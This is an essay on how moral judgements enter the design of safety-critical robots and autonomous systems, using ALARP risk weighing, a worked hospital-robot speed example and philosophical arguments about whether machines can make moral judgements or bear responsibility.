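# Human and automated moral judgement in the design of safety-critical robots and autonomous systems

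## Which moral judgements go into designing a safety-critical robot?

A safety-critical robot or autonomous system is a machine that can injure people and that works, at least part of the time, without a person controlling each action. The best-known examples are automated vehicles (road vehicles whose software does the driving for all or part of a trip), but surgical robots and the motorised carts that carry medicines around hospitals also qualify. Industrial robots and automated trains have been at work for decades, but Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that these older machines either worked in a space closed off from people or could do little damage. Designers can settle most questions about who may be exposed to a robot arm by putting a fence around it, but when there is no fence they have to settle those questions in some other way.

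Their answers are moral judgements, whether or not anyone on the project calls them that. An evaluative moral judgement is a verdict that an outcome, action or risk is good, bad, permissible or unacceptable, as opposed to an estimate of what will happen. Software already produces many of the estimates. How much of the verdict could it also produce without a person deciding the case (automated moral judgement)? Could people withdraw altogether, so that nobody sets, reviews or can overturn the result (full automation)? Answering either question requires knowing where the verdicts are made, and many are made in what looks like ordinary engineering.

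### Risk, and how much of it to accept

Safety engineers mostly agree on their basic terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide by Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. Robot ethicists have extended the word to cover ethical hazards such as deception, which need not cause physical injury. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and probability is how likely it is over a year, a trip or a working life. Risk combines the two. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) takes this definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide that underlies the risk standards for both machinery and medical devices.

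No machine that moves among people is free of risk, so engineers need a rule for when they may stop reducing it. In Britain the rule is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the test deliberately favours safety. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly too much, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly justified. Most decisions fall somewhere between these, and HSE warns its own staff that there is no simple formula for them.

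HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE values preventing a death at £1,336,800 and a slight injury at £300, in 2003 values, with the other injuries in between. On these figures, removing the risk entirely is worth £9,283, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a safeguard costing £50,000. Under ALARP, the company must also apply a disproportion factor, which HSE thinks is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, so spending up to about £93,000 might be reasonable.

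The casualty numbers, the chance of an explosion and the life of the plant are descriptive claims about what will happen, and events could prove them wrong. Events cannot establish that a death is as bad as 4,456 slight injuries, which is what HSE's two prices imply, or that the right disproportion factor is 10 rather than 3. To set the prices and the factor, someone has to rank the harms and accept the remaining risk.

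The prices are partly factual, since they include lost output and medical bills, and an economist can find out what people would pay to avoid an injury. But whether a company may expose strangers to injury on the strength of those prices is a moral judgement. Estimating probabilities can involve moral judgement too. Where a probability is uncertain, HSE wants the company to show that its inputs were conservative or to justify the range it tested, and how cautious an estimate ought to be depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. Facts and moral judgements can still be distinguished, although some numbers in a safety file involve both. HSE warns in its checklist that a cost-benefit analysis alone does not amount to a case that a risk is ALARP.

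### A hospital robot

An invented example shows how much can depend on a single number that expresses a value judgement. Suppose a hospital must choose between two speed settings for a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. On the fast setting, the engineers expect the robot to cause 2 minor injuries a year to people in the corridors, and late medicines to cause 0.1 serious harms a year to patients, or one every ten years. On the slow setting, they expect 0.5 minor injuries and 0.2 serious harms a year.

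Let one serious harm count as much as *w* minor ones. The yearly burden is then 2 + 0.1*w* on the fast setting and 0.5 + 0.2*w* on the slow one, so the fast setting is better when *w* exceeds 15. Software can estimate the four harm rates from simulations or incident logs, and better data would improve the estimates, but data about corridors cannot determine *w*.

The hospital could try to take *w* from the values that governments publish for injuries. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a workplace injury at £45,600 if it causes seven or more days' absence and £1,300 if it causes up to six. For road casualties, Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives £271,003 for a serious injury and £20,892 for a slight one (in 2023 prices, despite the title). *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology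 2025* (2025), from the American regulator of trucks and buses, values lost quality of life as a fraction of the value of a statistical life: 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.047 for a moderate one and 0.105 for a serious one. Using the ratios between these values in the invented example gives the following totals, in units of one minor injury a year.

| Source of the weights | Harms compared | *w* | Fast | Slow |
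|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport Scotland | serious and slight road injury | 13 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| FMCSA | moderate and minor injury | 15.7 | 3.57 | 3.63 |
| FMCSA | serious and minor injury | 35 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| HSE, values for 2024/25 | long and short absence from work | 35 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| HSE, values for 2003 | serious and slight injury | 68 | 8.8 | 14.2 |

The slow setting comes out better on the road figures and the fast one on the rest, in one case only slightly. These sources do not really contradict one another, because they classify injuries differently. HSE's current classes are based on days off work, which is an odd measure of injury to someone already in hospital. The hospital has to decide which classes fit its patients, and in this example that decision determines the speed.

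A total also doesn't show who gets hurt. The minor injuries fall on visitors and staff in the corridors, and the serious harms on patients waiting for medicine. Suppose the human porters whom the robot replaces caused 1 minor injury and 0.3 serious harms a year. With *w* at 35, the porters' burden was 11.5, so both settings reduce the burden, and the fast one reduces it more. But the fast setting doubles the injuries in the corridors, while the slow one makes both groups safer. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that moving risk from some people to others needs an explicit justification even where the overall risk falls. Their example is a vehicle that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid hitting someone. The people who take on the extra risk have often not consented to it, and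 may not know that a machine is distributing it.

Menon and Alexander describe two policies that could lead the hospital to choose different settings. "Fairness in improvement" means seeking a similar reduction in every risk, which favours the slow setting. "Fairness in outcome" means reducing the gravest risks first, even if the lesser ones are not reduced at all, which favours the fast setting if the patients' risk counts as graver. Both policies are compatible with keeping the overall risk ALARP, so the hospital cannot use the legal test to decide between them.

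### When the judging happens

Some of these choices are made when requirements are set, before there is a design. Steimers and Schneider start their risk management process by defining acceptable risk, before any search for hazards. They say the acceptable level depends on factors such as the extent of the damage, the benefit, the cost and whether people take the risk voluntarily, and that it derives largely from a tacit social consensus. They cite nuclear power in Germany, where parliamentary majorities settled the balance of risk and benefit until accidents changed the public's mind. Writing in 2022, they found few recognisable social positions on artificial intelligence, so a designer may well find that the public has no view yet on robots in hospital corridors.

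Evaluating the design also calls for judgement. An inspector usually compares the precautions with recognised good practice, which HSE works out in discussion with employers, trade unions and others. A new technology may have no good practice to compare with, so the parties go back to first principles and weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, for example by considering whether a better sensor for the hospital robot is worth its price. Developers commonly set out their answer in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system has a required property in a stated context. Much of the design is already fixed by then. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable in design* defines the design stage as everything from the selection of a concept to the detailed specification, and a hospital that chose a wheeled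 robot over a pneumatic tube decided at the concept stage that people in the corridors would bear some risk.

How the machine behaves in operation also involves moral judgement. Menon and Alexander discuss an automated vehicle that keeps to the side of its lane nearer a small car and further from a truck. This makes the vehicle's own passengers safer but puts the people in the small car at greater risk. Human drivers do the same in the moment, but engineers made the choice for the automated vehicle months earlier, without the pressure of the road, so the public may reasonably hold them to a higher standard. (Menon and Alexander set aside machines that go on learning while in use.) They also separate the engineers' own ethics, such as honesty and rigour, from the ethics that govern the system's behaviour; a scrupulous team can still build a vehicle whose priorities many people would reject.

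Writers on machine ethics have classified machines by how much of this last kind of judging the machine does itself. James Moor, a philosopher of computing, distinguished four kinds. An ethical impact agent has moral consequences whether or not its makers intended them, as any hospital robot does. An implicit ethical agent has built-in safeguards, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motor, but does no moral reasoning. An explicit ethical agent reasons about moral considerations, and might weigh the harm of a late dose against the risk of bruising someone's shin before choosing its speed. A full ethical agent would do this with consciousness, intentionality and free will. In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen say a machine has operational morality if its designers and users make all the morally significant choices, and functional morality if it can itself assess and respond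 to some morally relevant features of a situation. Charisi and colleagues take up Wallach and Allen's suggestion that a machine's possible ethical sensitivity depends on how far it can act on its own, and conclude that moral agency in machines is a matter of degree. The two-speed robot is an implicit ethical agent with operational morality. Moor's explicit ethical agent is the first of his four kinds to count as an artificial moral agent, which is a machine that does its own moral reasoning about a situation without a person's input at that moment.

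### From intention to specification

If designers make the moral judgements in advance, they have to give them to the machine as a specification, and some of what they intend gets lost. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do, which is implicit and often ambiguous, and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. The hospital wants its robot to deliver medicines promptly without hurting anyone, but the engineers can only specify a top speed, a stopping distance and a list of things to steer around. That may be enough on an empty test floor, but it doesn't cover what everybody would want the robot to do when a resuscitation team comes running round the corner or a confused patient follows it into a lift.

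Burton and colleagues trace the gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The complexity of the surroundings is clearest in what they call an open context, an environment too varied and changeable to specify completely at design time. Their main example is city traffic, where road users differ in size, speed and ability, new forms of transport keep arriving, and people will change their behaviour once automated vehicles are on the road. The transfer of decisions widens the gap because human drivers used their own judgement where the rules fell short. Drivers cross a solid white line to get round an obstacle in the lane, although this is illegal. An automated vehicle that kept to the rule could cause a rear-end collision, so someone must now specify in advance when it may break the rule.

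Burton and colleagues worry far more about that kind of case than about the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. They think the trolley problem is a poor guide to design. Engineers specify cautious driving so that such a choice seldom arises, and would not specify the choice itself. The thought experiment also holds everything else equal, whereas on a real road small differences in the situation affect what is permissible.

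Machine learning spares designers from writing a complete list of rules, but Burton and colleagues argue that they must then show that what the system learned matches what they meant. This is hard because they cannot easily see how the system reaches its answers. A learned classifier might give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian, then give 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign in the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye.

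Their other case is the AI Clinician, an advisory system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for intensive-care patients with sepsis. It uses 48 variables to place a patient in one of 750 states, and its recommendation depends only on the present state, not the patient's history. The intention was to treat and cure the patient, but the specification was to take actions likely to move the patient towards higher-scoring states. A doctor can see when a patient already has too much fluid, but the system has only the electronic record, which misses some of the fluid balance, so it may recommend more. A doctor makes the final decision, but a busy doctor may come to accept the advice without questioning it. Burton and colleagues argue from these two cases and do not measure the gap between intention and specification, so they establish how it arises better than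 how large it is in any particular machine.

They connect it to two further gaps. On a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had relevant control over the action and relevant knowledge of what it would lead to. Ignorance due to negligence is no excuse. A manufacturer that could not fully specify its intentions, and could not foresee what the system would do, may meet neither condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. There is also a liability gap if injured people then bear their own losses because no manufacturer, operator or user has to compensate them.

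For now, designers narrow the semantic gap mainly by restricting what the system does. They confine automated vehicles to mapped districts, keep a safety driver on board during tests, or have the vehicle pull over when a situation is ambiguous, and they expect to relax these limits as they gather evidence from use. Each limit makes the system less useful. A hospital could send its robot only through the service corridors, where it would meet almost nobody, but if that route is longer, the medicines arrive late, so whoever sets the limit is choosing a value for *w*.

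## Why might moral judgement resist full automation?

Software could estimate every harm rate in the hospital example and somebody would still have to choose *w*, the number of minor injuries that count for as much as one serious harm. Could software choose *w* too? Several philosophers have argued that it could not, or that it should not. Few of them had hospital robots in mind. They mostly wrote about weapons that select their own targets, or about moral machines in general, and some of their arguments carry over to safety engineering much better than others. (Whether robots need to reason morally at all is a separate dispute, which Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, follow through a critique by van Wynsberghe and Robbins and a rebuttal by Formosa and Ryan.)

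### Writing moral judgement down

Codifiability is the claim that people could write down correct moral judgement as rules that anyone could follow without further judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser deny this in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), a paper about autonomous weapons.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement.
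2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Their case against codes goes back to the philosopher John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however carefully a moral code was written, cases would keep turning up in which following it mechanically seemed wrong. Suppose the hospital tells its robot to give way to anyone in the corridor. The rule fails when a bored teenager stands in front of the robot while it is carrying adrenaline to a cardiac arrest, so the engineers add an exception for emergencies. That exception fails when the person in the way is on crutches, and if McDowell is right, the engineers will never finish adding exceptions.

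Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher most closely associated with moral particularism, goes further and holds that moral reasoning does not require principles at all, because a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another. Delivering a drug early is usually good, for example, but not if it spoils within minutes of leaving the fridge. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, distinguishes this view from McDowell's, since someone can think that every list of rules is incomplete and still find rules useful. The argument against machines requires only that the rules be incomplete, which many philosophers who believe in principles would accept. John Stuart Mill thought that hardly any kind of action was always obligatory or always wrong. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and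 form a considered opinion. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a similar view of genuine dilemmas in 2017.

The weak point is the claim that a machine needs a code. A programmer who trains a neural network writes instructions for adjusting numerical weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and none of those instructions mentions harm or consent. If "codify" means writing moral rules that a person could follow, the argument doesn't apply to a trained network, which needs no such rules. If "codify" means producing any finite procedure that a computer could run, the trained weights are a code, but McDowell gave no reason to think such a code is impossible, since his evidence concerns principles that people can state. Graff notes that Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that neural networks might offer a way to learn morality. Purves and colleagues say that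 their argument, if correct, applies to every future machine, but to establish that they would need to show that no computable procedure could match good moral judgement.

There is a good argument against relying on hand-written rules alone. Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, gives a recent example. Limarga and colleagues built a formal reasoning system in which reasoning about duties overrides reasoning about consequences when further evidence, such as a duty, comes in. The system can change its recommendation, but its designers decided that duties take priority when they wrote the calculus, and nobody can discuss with the system why they should. Richter doubts that learning solves this problem, because training can reinforce a behaviour but provides no way to examine whether the norm it optimises towards is justified. A hospital that trained a network on past decisions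 about robot speeds would get a value of *w* without anyone writing one down, but that value would be the one implied by those decisions, whether or not they were good.

In safety engineering, the codifiability argument applies most directly to setting requirements, because a specification is a set of written rules. The "semantic gap" that Burton and colleagues describe between intention and specification is roughly what one would expect from McDowell's argument. Still, engineers routinely write incomplete rules. A walking-pace speed limit for a hospital robot will sometimes be wrong, but the hospital can accept that if the limit is nearly always right and someone can override it. The argument is therefore a better reason to keep the override than to abandon the rule.

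### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser grant that a machine without moral judgement might still do better than a soldier, because it may make fewer mistakes such as taking a shovel for a rifle or firing too late. They therefore offer a further argument, which would apply even to a machine that always did the correct thing. They argue that anyone who takes a life should do so for the right reasons, and that acting for a reason involves some attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the action. Machines, they argue, have no such attitudes, so a machine that kills does something morally deficient even when it picks a legitimate target.

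They support this with the examples of two soldiers. One kills only legitimate targets, but out of racial hatred. The other is a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without feeling their moral force. Many people would be uneasy about either soldier, and more uneasy about a government policy of recruiting thousands like him. Purves and colleagues think that a policy of deploying autonomous weapons deserves the same unease.

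They think the unease is a strong reason against such weapons, but one that other considerations can outweigh, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They discuss a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons, but they accept that its ability to spare civilians would be a moral improvement.

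That concession matters a good deal for safety, because correct behaviour may be enough for most machines that can injure people. If a hospital robot stops for a visitor crossing a corridor, she avoids injury whether or not it stopped out of respect for her. Purves and colleagues take their demand for right intention from just war theory, which concerns when people may kill on purpose, and a hospital robot is not meant to kill anyone.

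Correct behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks if the machine was responding to the wrong thing. If a robot stopped for every test dummy, but all the dummies wore hospital gowns, it may have learned to stop for gowns. So even a safety engineer cares about a machine's "reasons", meaning the features of the situation on which its output depends. She can investigate them by putting a dummy in an overcoat, without knowing whether the robot has beliefs.

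The right-reasons argument is therefore mainly about machines in operation, and is strong only where the machine chooses whom to harm. It also applies to the people who set requirements, who certainly have reasons. Menon and Alexander's automated vehicle, for example, keeps closer to small cars than to trucks. If its makers chose that position because people in small cars are less likely to sue, they acted badly, even if someone else could justify the same position with good reasons.

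### Noticing what matters

Graff takes on trained machines as well as rule-based ones. What he thinks they lack is moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. He draws the idea from McDowell and other followers of Aristotle, including Martha Nussbaum, who likens the skill to playing jazz, and Stuart Hampshire, who likens it to translating. People who have it often just see what they ought to do, as they might recognise a face. His argument comes to this:

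1. An agent needs moral sensitivity to do right reliably across the full range of human situations.
2. Written rules cannot supply it, because a rule refers to types of feature that recur, and some of what matters in a situation is unique to it.
3. Training on examples might supply it, but we could not reliably tell in advance that it had.
4. So we have no machine that we could trust across that full range, and foreseeable technology will not give us one.

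His example for rules is a care robot that reminds an elderly man to take his medicine, which the man refuses to do. A rule of the form "if features F₁ to Fₙ are present, do A" might make the robot alert his family whenever skipping the drug raises the risk of a lethal disease. Whether the robot should alert them depends on how well the man can still decide for himself and on whether his family is overbearing. The programmers could add the condition that the family is "appropriately concerned", but they would then need rules for recognising appropriate concern, which people show through how often they visit, what they say and their tone of voice.

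Graff's argument about trained systems draws on Wittgenstein, who pointed out that any finite set of examples can be continued in indefinitely many ways. A pupil who has written 2, 4, 6, 8 may have learned to add two forever, or to add two up to 1,000 and four after that. Nearly all human pupils continue in the same way because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar bodies and upbringings, and they flinch at the same things. A parent correcting a child can ask how she would feel if someone did that to her, whereas a network gets the label "wrong", or perhaps a number for how wrong.

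A care robot may learn the wrong lesson from its training. Suppose its patient must avoid gluten but sometimes forgets, and its trainers teach it to step in when he orders the wrong food. It may learn to object to anything that looks like bread. Nobody notices until a shop starts selling gluten-free loaves, and the robot then interferes with the man's choices for no good reason. Graff compares this with image classifiers, which can correctly label a picture as a panda and then label it a gibbon after changes too slight to matter to a human viewer.

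Graff expects additional training examples to help less with moral judgement than they did with images and language. A photograph contains everything that a classifier needs, but a moral situation may depend on sounds, gestures and shared memories that trainers would struggle to get into a dataset. New technologies also keep changing the situations. Graff also responds to the objection that people make moral mistakes. He argues that we can correct people and tell from their responses whether they have seen the point, and that we stop giving moral tasks to someone who never responds to correction. With a network, we can only retrain it, and it cannot confirm that it has understood.

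This answer is weaker than it was for the networks Graff had in mind. Anyone can now ask a language model (a model trained on text to produce text) to imagine a situation from the patient's side, and it will usually reply sensibly, although a sensible reply may be poor evidence of what a robot running the model would do. More generally, Wittgenstein's problem about finite examples applies to every test of every machine, including brakes and pacemakers, which share no form of life with us either. Engineers trust a pacemaker because they understand its mechanism, limit the conditions in which it works and watch for failures. They understand a trained network's mechanism much less well, so Graff is right that test scores alone should not reassure them, but a shared upbringing is only one possible substitute for that understanding.

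Graff suggests that machines are more suitable where people act for a public body, so that personal relationships matter less, and where we don't want officials to use their own discretion. His example is disaster triage, since most countries already use checklists or decision trees to decide which patients to treat first. As a warning, he cites the Dutch tax office, which falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. Many had made innocent administrative errors. Several parliamentarians and journalists blamed the scandal partly on officials' reliance on checklists and algorithms, which left them too little freedom to look at individual cases. Graff also accepts that, although driving calls for discretion, we might still choose automated vehicles because they save lives.

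A robot in a hospital corridor encounters both kinds of setting. Passing strangers at a safe distance is fairly impersonal, but deciding whether a confused patient who follows the robot into a lift is lost, lonely or simply going to the same floor takes something like moral sensitivity. Graff's main point about trained systems concerns what we can know about them, so his argument is most relevant to evaluating designs. It implies that an assessor should find out which of these tasks the robot will face before accepting its test results.

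### Who answers for the verdict?

Even if a machine noticed everything relevant, it might still matter that the verdict came from a machine. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with professional ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow hopes most readers will find Adam's conduct foolish and shallow, although nobody would mind if he used an app to calculate mortgage interest or trusted a mechanic about his engine.

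Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, explains the difference with two claims. The first is that a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be about what he did, and the quality of the app will not comfort him. The second is that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. We listen to someone who has faced such a choice and speaks about it seriously, but the same words are banal on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and we cannot make sense of its feeling remorse. Sparrow concludes that a machine cannot make a moral decision in Adam's place and can advise him only as a book might.

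Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changes the story so that the adviser is Hal, an AI that knows Adam better than anyone else does. Hal has spent so long with him that it can predict most of his choices. Adam, who knew his father better than anyone, cannot decide what to do. Time is running out and he has considered tossing a coin, so he asks Hal which choice best fits his values and his father's. This seems much less foolish than asking the adviser in the original story. Gogoshin adds that remorse may be how human morality works, but not the only way morality could work. Most human wrongdoing comes from weakness of will, selfishness or inattention, and it isn't clear that machines would share these faults.

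Gogoshin's case weakens the claim about advice. But Hal's prediction of what Adam would endorse is a descriptive estimate, and Gogoshin says that Adam remains responsible for the decision. Gogoshin and Sparrow agree about responsibility, the issue that matters most to a hospital deciding whether to switch on its robot.

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral zombies*, arguing that moral agency requires sentience. A moral zombie would behave exactly like a moral person but feel nothing, and she thinks algorithms are partial versions of one. Moral agents, she argues, must be able to respond to moral reasons and answer for what they do. Both abilities require an understanding of what it is to hurt someone, which requires some experience of pleasure and pain. A zombie may get off your foot if you tell it that it is hurting you, but if it has never felt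 pain, your pain is hardly its reason for moving. We have no good evidence that algorithms feel anything, so we have no good reason to count them as moral agents. Véliz therefore merges two of Moor's categories from the previous section. In her view, an explicit ethical agent, able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, must also be a full ethical agent.

A functionalist about morality would answer that a machine is a moral agent if it responds appropriately to moral considerations and changes its behaviour when criticised, because being a moral agent consists only in acting like one. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a related position in 2004, which they called "mind-less morality". They call an agent accountable for a harm if it was the source of the harm, and responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, so on their view a machine can be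 accountable without having a mind.

Véliz doubts that machines will ever fully match human moral behaviour, because programmers can give them only proxies for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, then have to add an exception for vaccinating children, and then more exceptions. This is the codifiability argument again, and systems that learn pose the same problem for it. Véliz considers her second argument more important. She argues that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame and grow careless. That is a good reason not to call machines moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they aren't.

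Véliz's evidence from psychopaths is also less decisive than it seems. Psychopaths can be as intelligent as anyone else but lack moral emotions, and she takes this to show that intelligence without feeling does not produce moral agency. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would welcome that conclusion, but they note that the data also fit the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and aren't moved by them. On that view, moral emotions motivate people to act on their judgements, and a robot may not need such emotions because its designers can make its judgements control its brakes directly.

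An accident investigator can use Floridi and Sanders's distinction to identify the robot as the source of an injury while leaving open who is to blame, without taking a side on whether machines have minds. Sparrow answers that the designers or users are responsible for whatever the machine does, even in situations they could not foresee, and that this may be a strong reason not to use the machine where the stakes are high. That fits awkwardly with the Aristotelian conditions that Burton and colleagues rely on, under which people deserve blame only for what they could relevantly control and know about. If the hospital's managers could not have foreseen what the robot did, a philosophical argument that some human must answer for it does not make it fair to blame them. For blame to be fair, particular people must be given the knowledge and control in advance. The arguments about authority and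 sentience therefore bear mainly on setting requirements and approving designs, since nobody is there to take over the decision when a robot is already swerving round a trolley.

### Where the rules come from

Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues that no foreseeable machine will deserve praise or blame. The argument traces a system's rules back to whatever supplied them, then traces the suppliers' own rules in the same way. If every chain reaches people outside the systems in that chain after a finite number of steps, the system is not a moral agent, and those people hold all the responsibility. A mousetrap, for example, follows a rule about the pressure on its trigger, but people gave it that rule, and nobody praises the mousetrap. Hew argues that every foreseeable machine is in the same position.

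Hew argues that machine learning does not make a machine a moral agent, because the program that changes the machine's behaviour stays as its human author wrote it. Neural networks might be an exception if some units could come to set the rules for others, but not if people determine the weights through training. To have a chance of being a moral agent, a machine would need to be part of a loop in which a system rewrites the rules of the system that supplies its own rules. Hew considers this beyond foreseeable technology but does not claim it is impossible.

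Our genes and upbringing came from other people, so the chains seem to lead outside us as well. Hew avoids this result by stipulating that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules. Most of us want that answer, but his argument depends on assuming it. As Gogoshin observes, human values also come at least partly from outside, and philosophers have long disputed what makes them our own. Hew needs to explain why a woman who revises her values through a capacity for learning that she didn't choose supplies her own rules, while a network that revises its weights by a method it didn't choose does not. His best answer is probably that she can also revise how she revises, which is the loop he requires of machines. The disagreement then depends on how deeply a machine can revise itself, and that may change as technology does.

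Hew's criterion applies sensibly to supply chains, whatever its merits as a theory of agency. Hew denies that responsibility dwindles when machines build other machines, because a mousetrap at the end of the chain is the same mousetrap however many machines stand between it and a person. A hospital robot may contain a vision system that one firm designed, a second trained and a third installed. On Hew's view, having more people responsible does not reduce their responsibility, although he leaves it to others to decide how to divide it between them. This matters for setting requirements and for approval, but the criterion does not measure how well a machine works in operation, and a machine that does not meet it can still be very reliable.

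### Will the program finish?

The most technical argument comes from computer science. A 1936 paper by Alan Turing laid the ground for what computer scientists call the halting problem. No single program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program then loops for ever if the prediction is that it would stop, and stops if the prediction is that it would loop. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so no checker can be right in every case.

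Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from data:

1. A moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation, in time to act on it.
2. Because of the halting problem, no checking program could guarantee that such a machine always will.
3. So such a machine is not a moral agent.

He imagines a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has already locked on to an airbase when civilians gather beside the target. The drone must work out whether to continue or abort. If the calculation never ends, the strike goes ahead even though the drone never decided that it should.

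Turing's theorem is sound, but it does not support Passamonti's use of it. It rules out a checker that works for all programs, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs will finish. An ordinary feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, performs a fixed number of calculations and then stops. Passamonti says that his conclusion holds for any machine learning model, but it is easy to prove that a network like this will finish.

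Even if a drone's moral program might run forever, the drone has to act by a deadline. Its designers can let the moral program run for at most *k* steps and have the drone carry out a default action if there is no answer by then. The combined program always finishes, whatever the moral program does. A machine that must act within seconds faces only the question of whether the moral program stops within *k* steps, which is decidable because one can run it for *k* steps and check.

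Passamonti could reply that a drone that has run out of time has not decided anything, which is true in his sense of moral agency. But an engineer has decided that the drone should abort by default rather than strike, so Passamonti's example is more useful as a lesson about setting requirements than as a proof about machines. A hospital robot usually stops where it is by default, which is fine unless it blocks a doorway that a resuscitation team needs.

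The argument could also apply to people. Passamonti assumes that a human operator would always reach a new decision, even if only to carry on, but some people freeze, and others are still thinking when the time to act has passed. Nobody can be certain that a given officer will decide in time, so if moral agency required that certainty, the officer would not be a moral agent either. One could exempt people by holding that the brain does something no computer can, but Passamonti does not argue for that. He concedes that many of the drone's decisions may be computable.

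The worry is stronger when it concerns the evaluation of designs. Rice's theorem, which extends the result about halting, implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as never producing a forbidden output. So nobody will build a moral checker that can correctly assess any software it receives. Safety engineers already handle this problem by refusing designs that they cannot analyse. Time is often a more pressing limit than undecidability. Passamonti mentions work by Stenseke on how the number of possible choices can make moral problems intractable, and a drone cannot use a calculation that finishes after it has to act. People have the same difficulty and rely on rough shortcuts, as machines can.

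### Three different conclusions

People who use these arguments often conflate three conclusions: that machines cannot make moral judgements, that they cannot make them reliably, and that they should not have the final say. None of these implies another.

The right-reasons argument and those of Sparrow, Véliz and Hew are all meant to show that machines cannot judge morally, because whatever they produce lacks something that a real moral judgement has, such as moral reasons, feeling or an author who deserves praise. This could be true even of a machine whose verdicts matched those of the wisest ethics committee in every case, so a safety assessor who accepts it learns nothing from it about how often the machine will hurt someone.

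Whether machines can judge reliably depends on the task, how many errors are tolerable and what the alternative is. The codifiability argument gives good reason to doubt hand-written rules in places as varied as a city street, and Graff gives good reason to doubt that test scores alone can establish how a trained system will behave somewhere new. Neither argument can show that machines do worse than people at a given task, because that requires measuring both.

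Whether giving a person the final say improves an unreliable machine's decisions depends on the reviewer as much as on the machine. Suppose, as an invented example, that a machine makes 1,000 decisions about when a hospital robot should give way, and 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions. That leaves 10 mistakes and adds about 10 new ones, so the total barely changes. If she overturns 2% of the correct decisions, the total rises to about 30, and the hospital would have been safer without her review.

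In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give another reason for people to have the final say, based on what it is to assert something. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as an act for which the speaker can be held to account. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that she ought to leave, has not really made the claim. Machines cannot answer for what they produce, so in their view a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for it. They admit that their explanation of why machines cannot be responsible, which involves expressive faces and bodies, is controversial, but their argument needs only the widely shared view that machines are not responsible.

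This is more convincing as a claim about permission than as a claim about evidence, where it seems too strong. A smoke alarm in an abandoned building gives you an excellent reason to leave, even if nobody alive would vouch for it. But when a hospital exposes visitors to a robot, the visitors are entitled to ask who decided the risk was acceptable, and to get an answer from someone who can defend or change the decision. Telling them that the software rated the risk as tolerable doesn't meet that entitlement, however accurate the software is.

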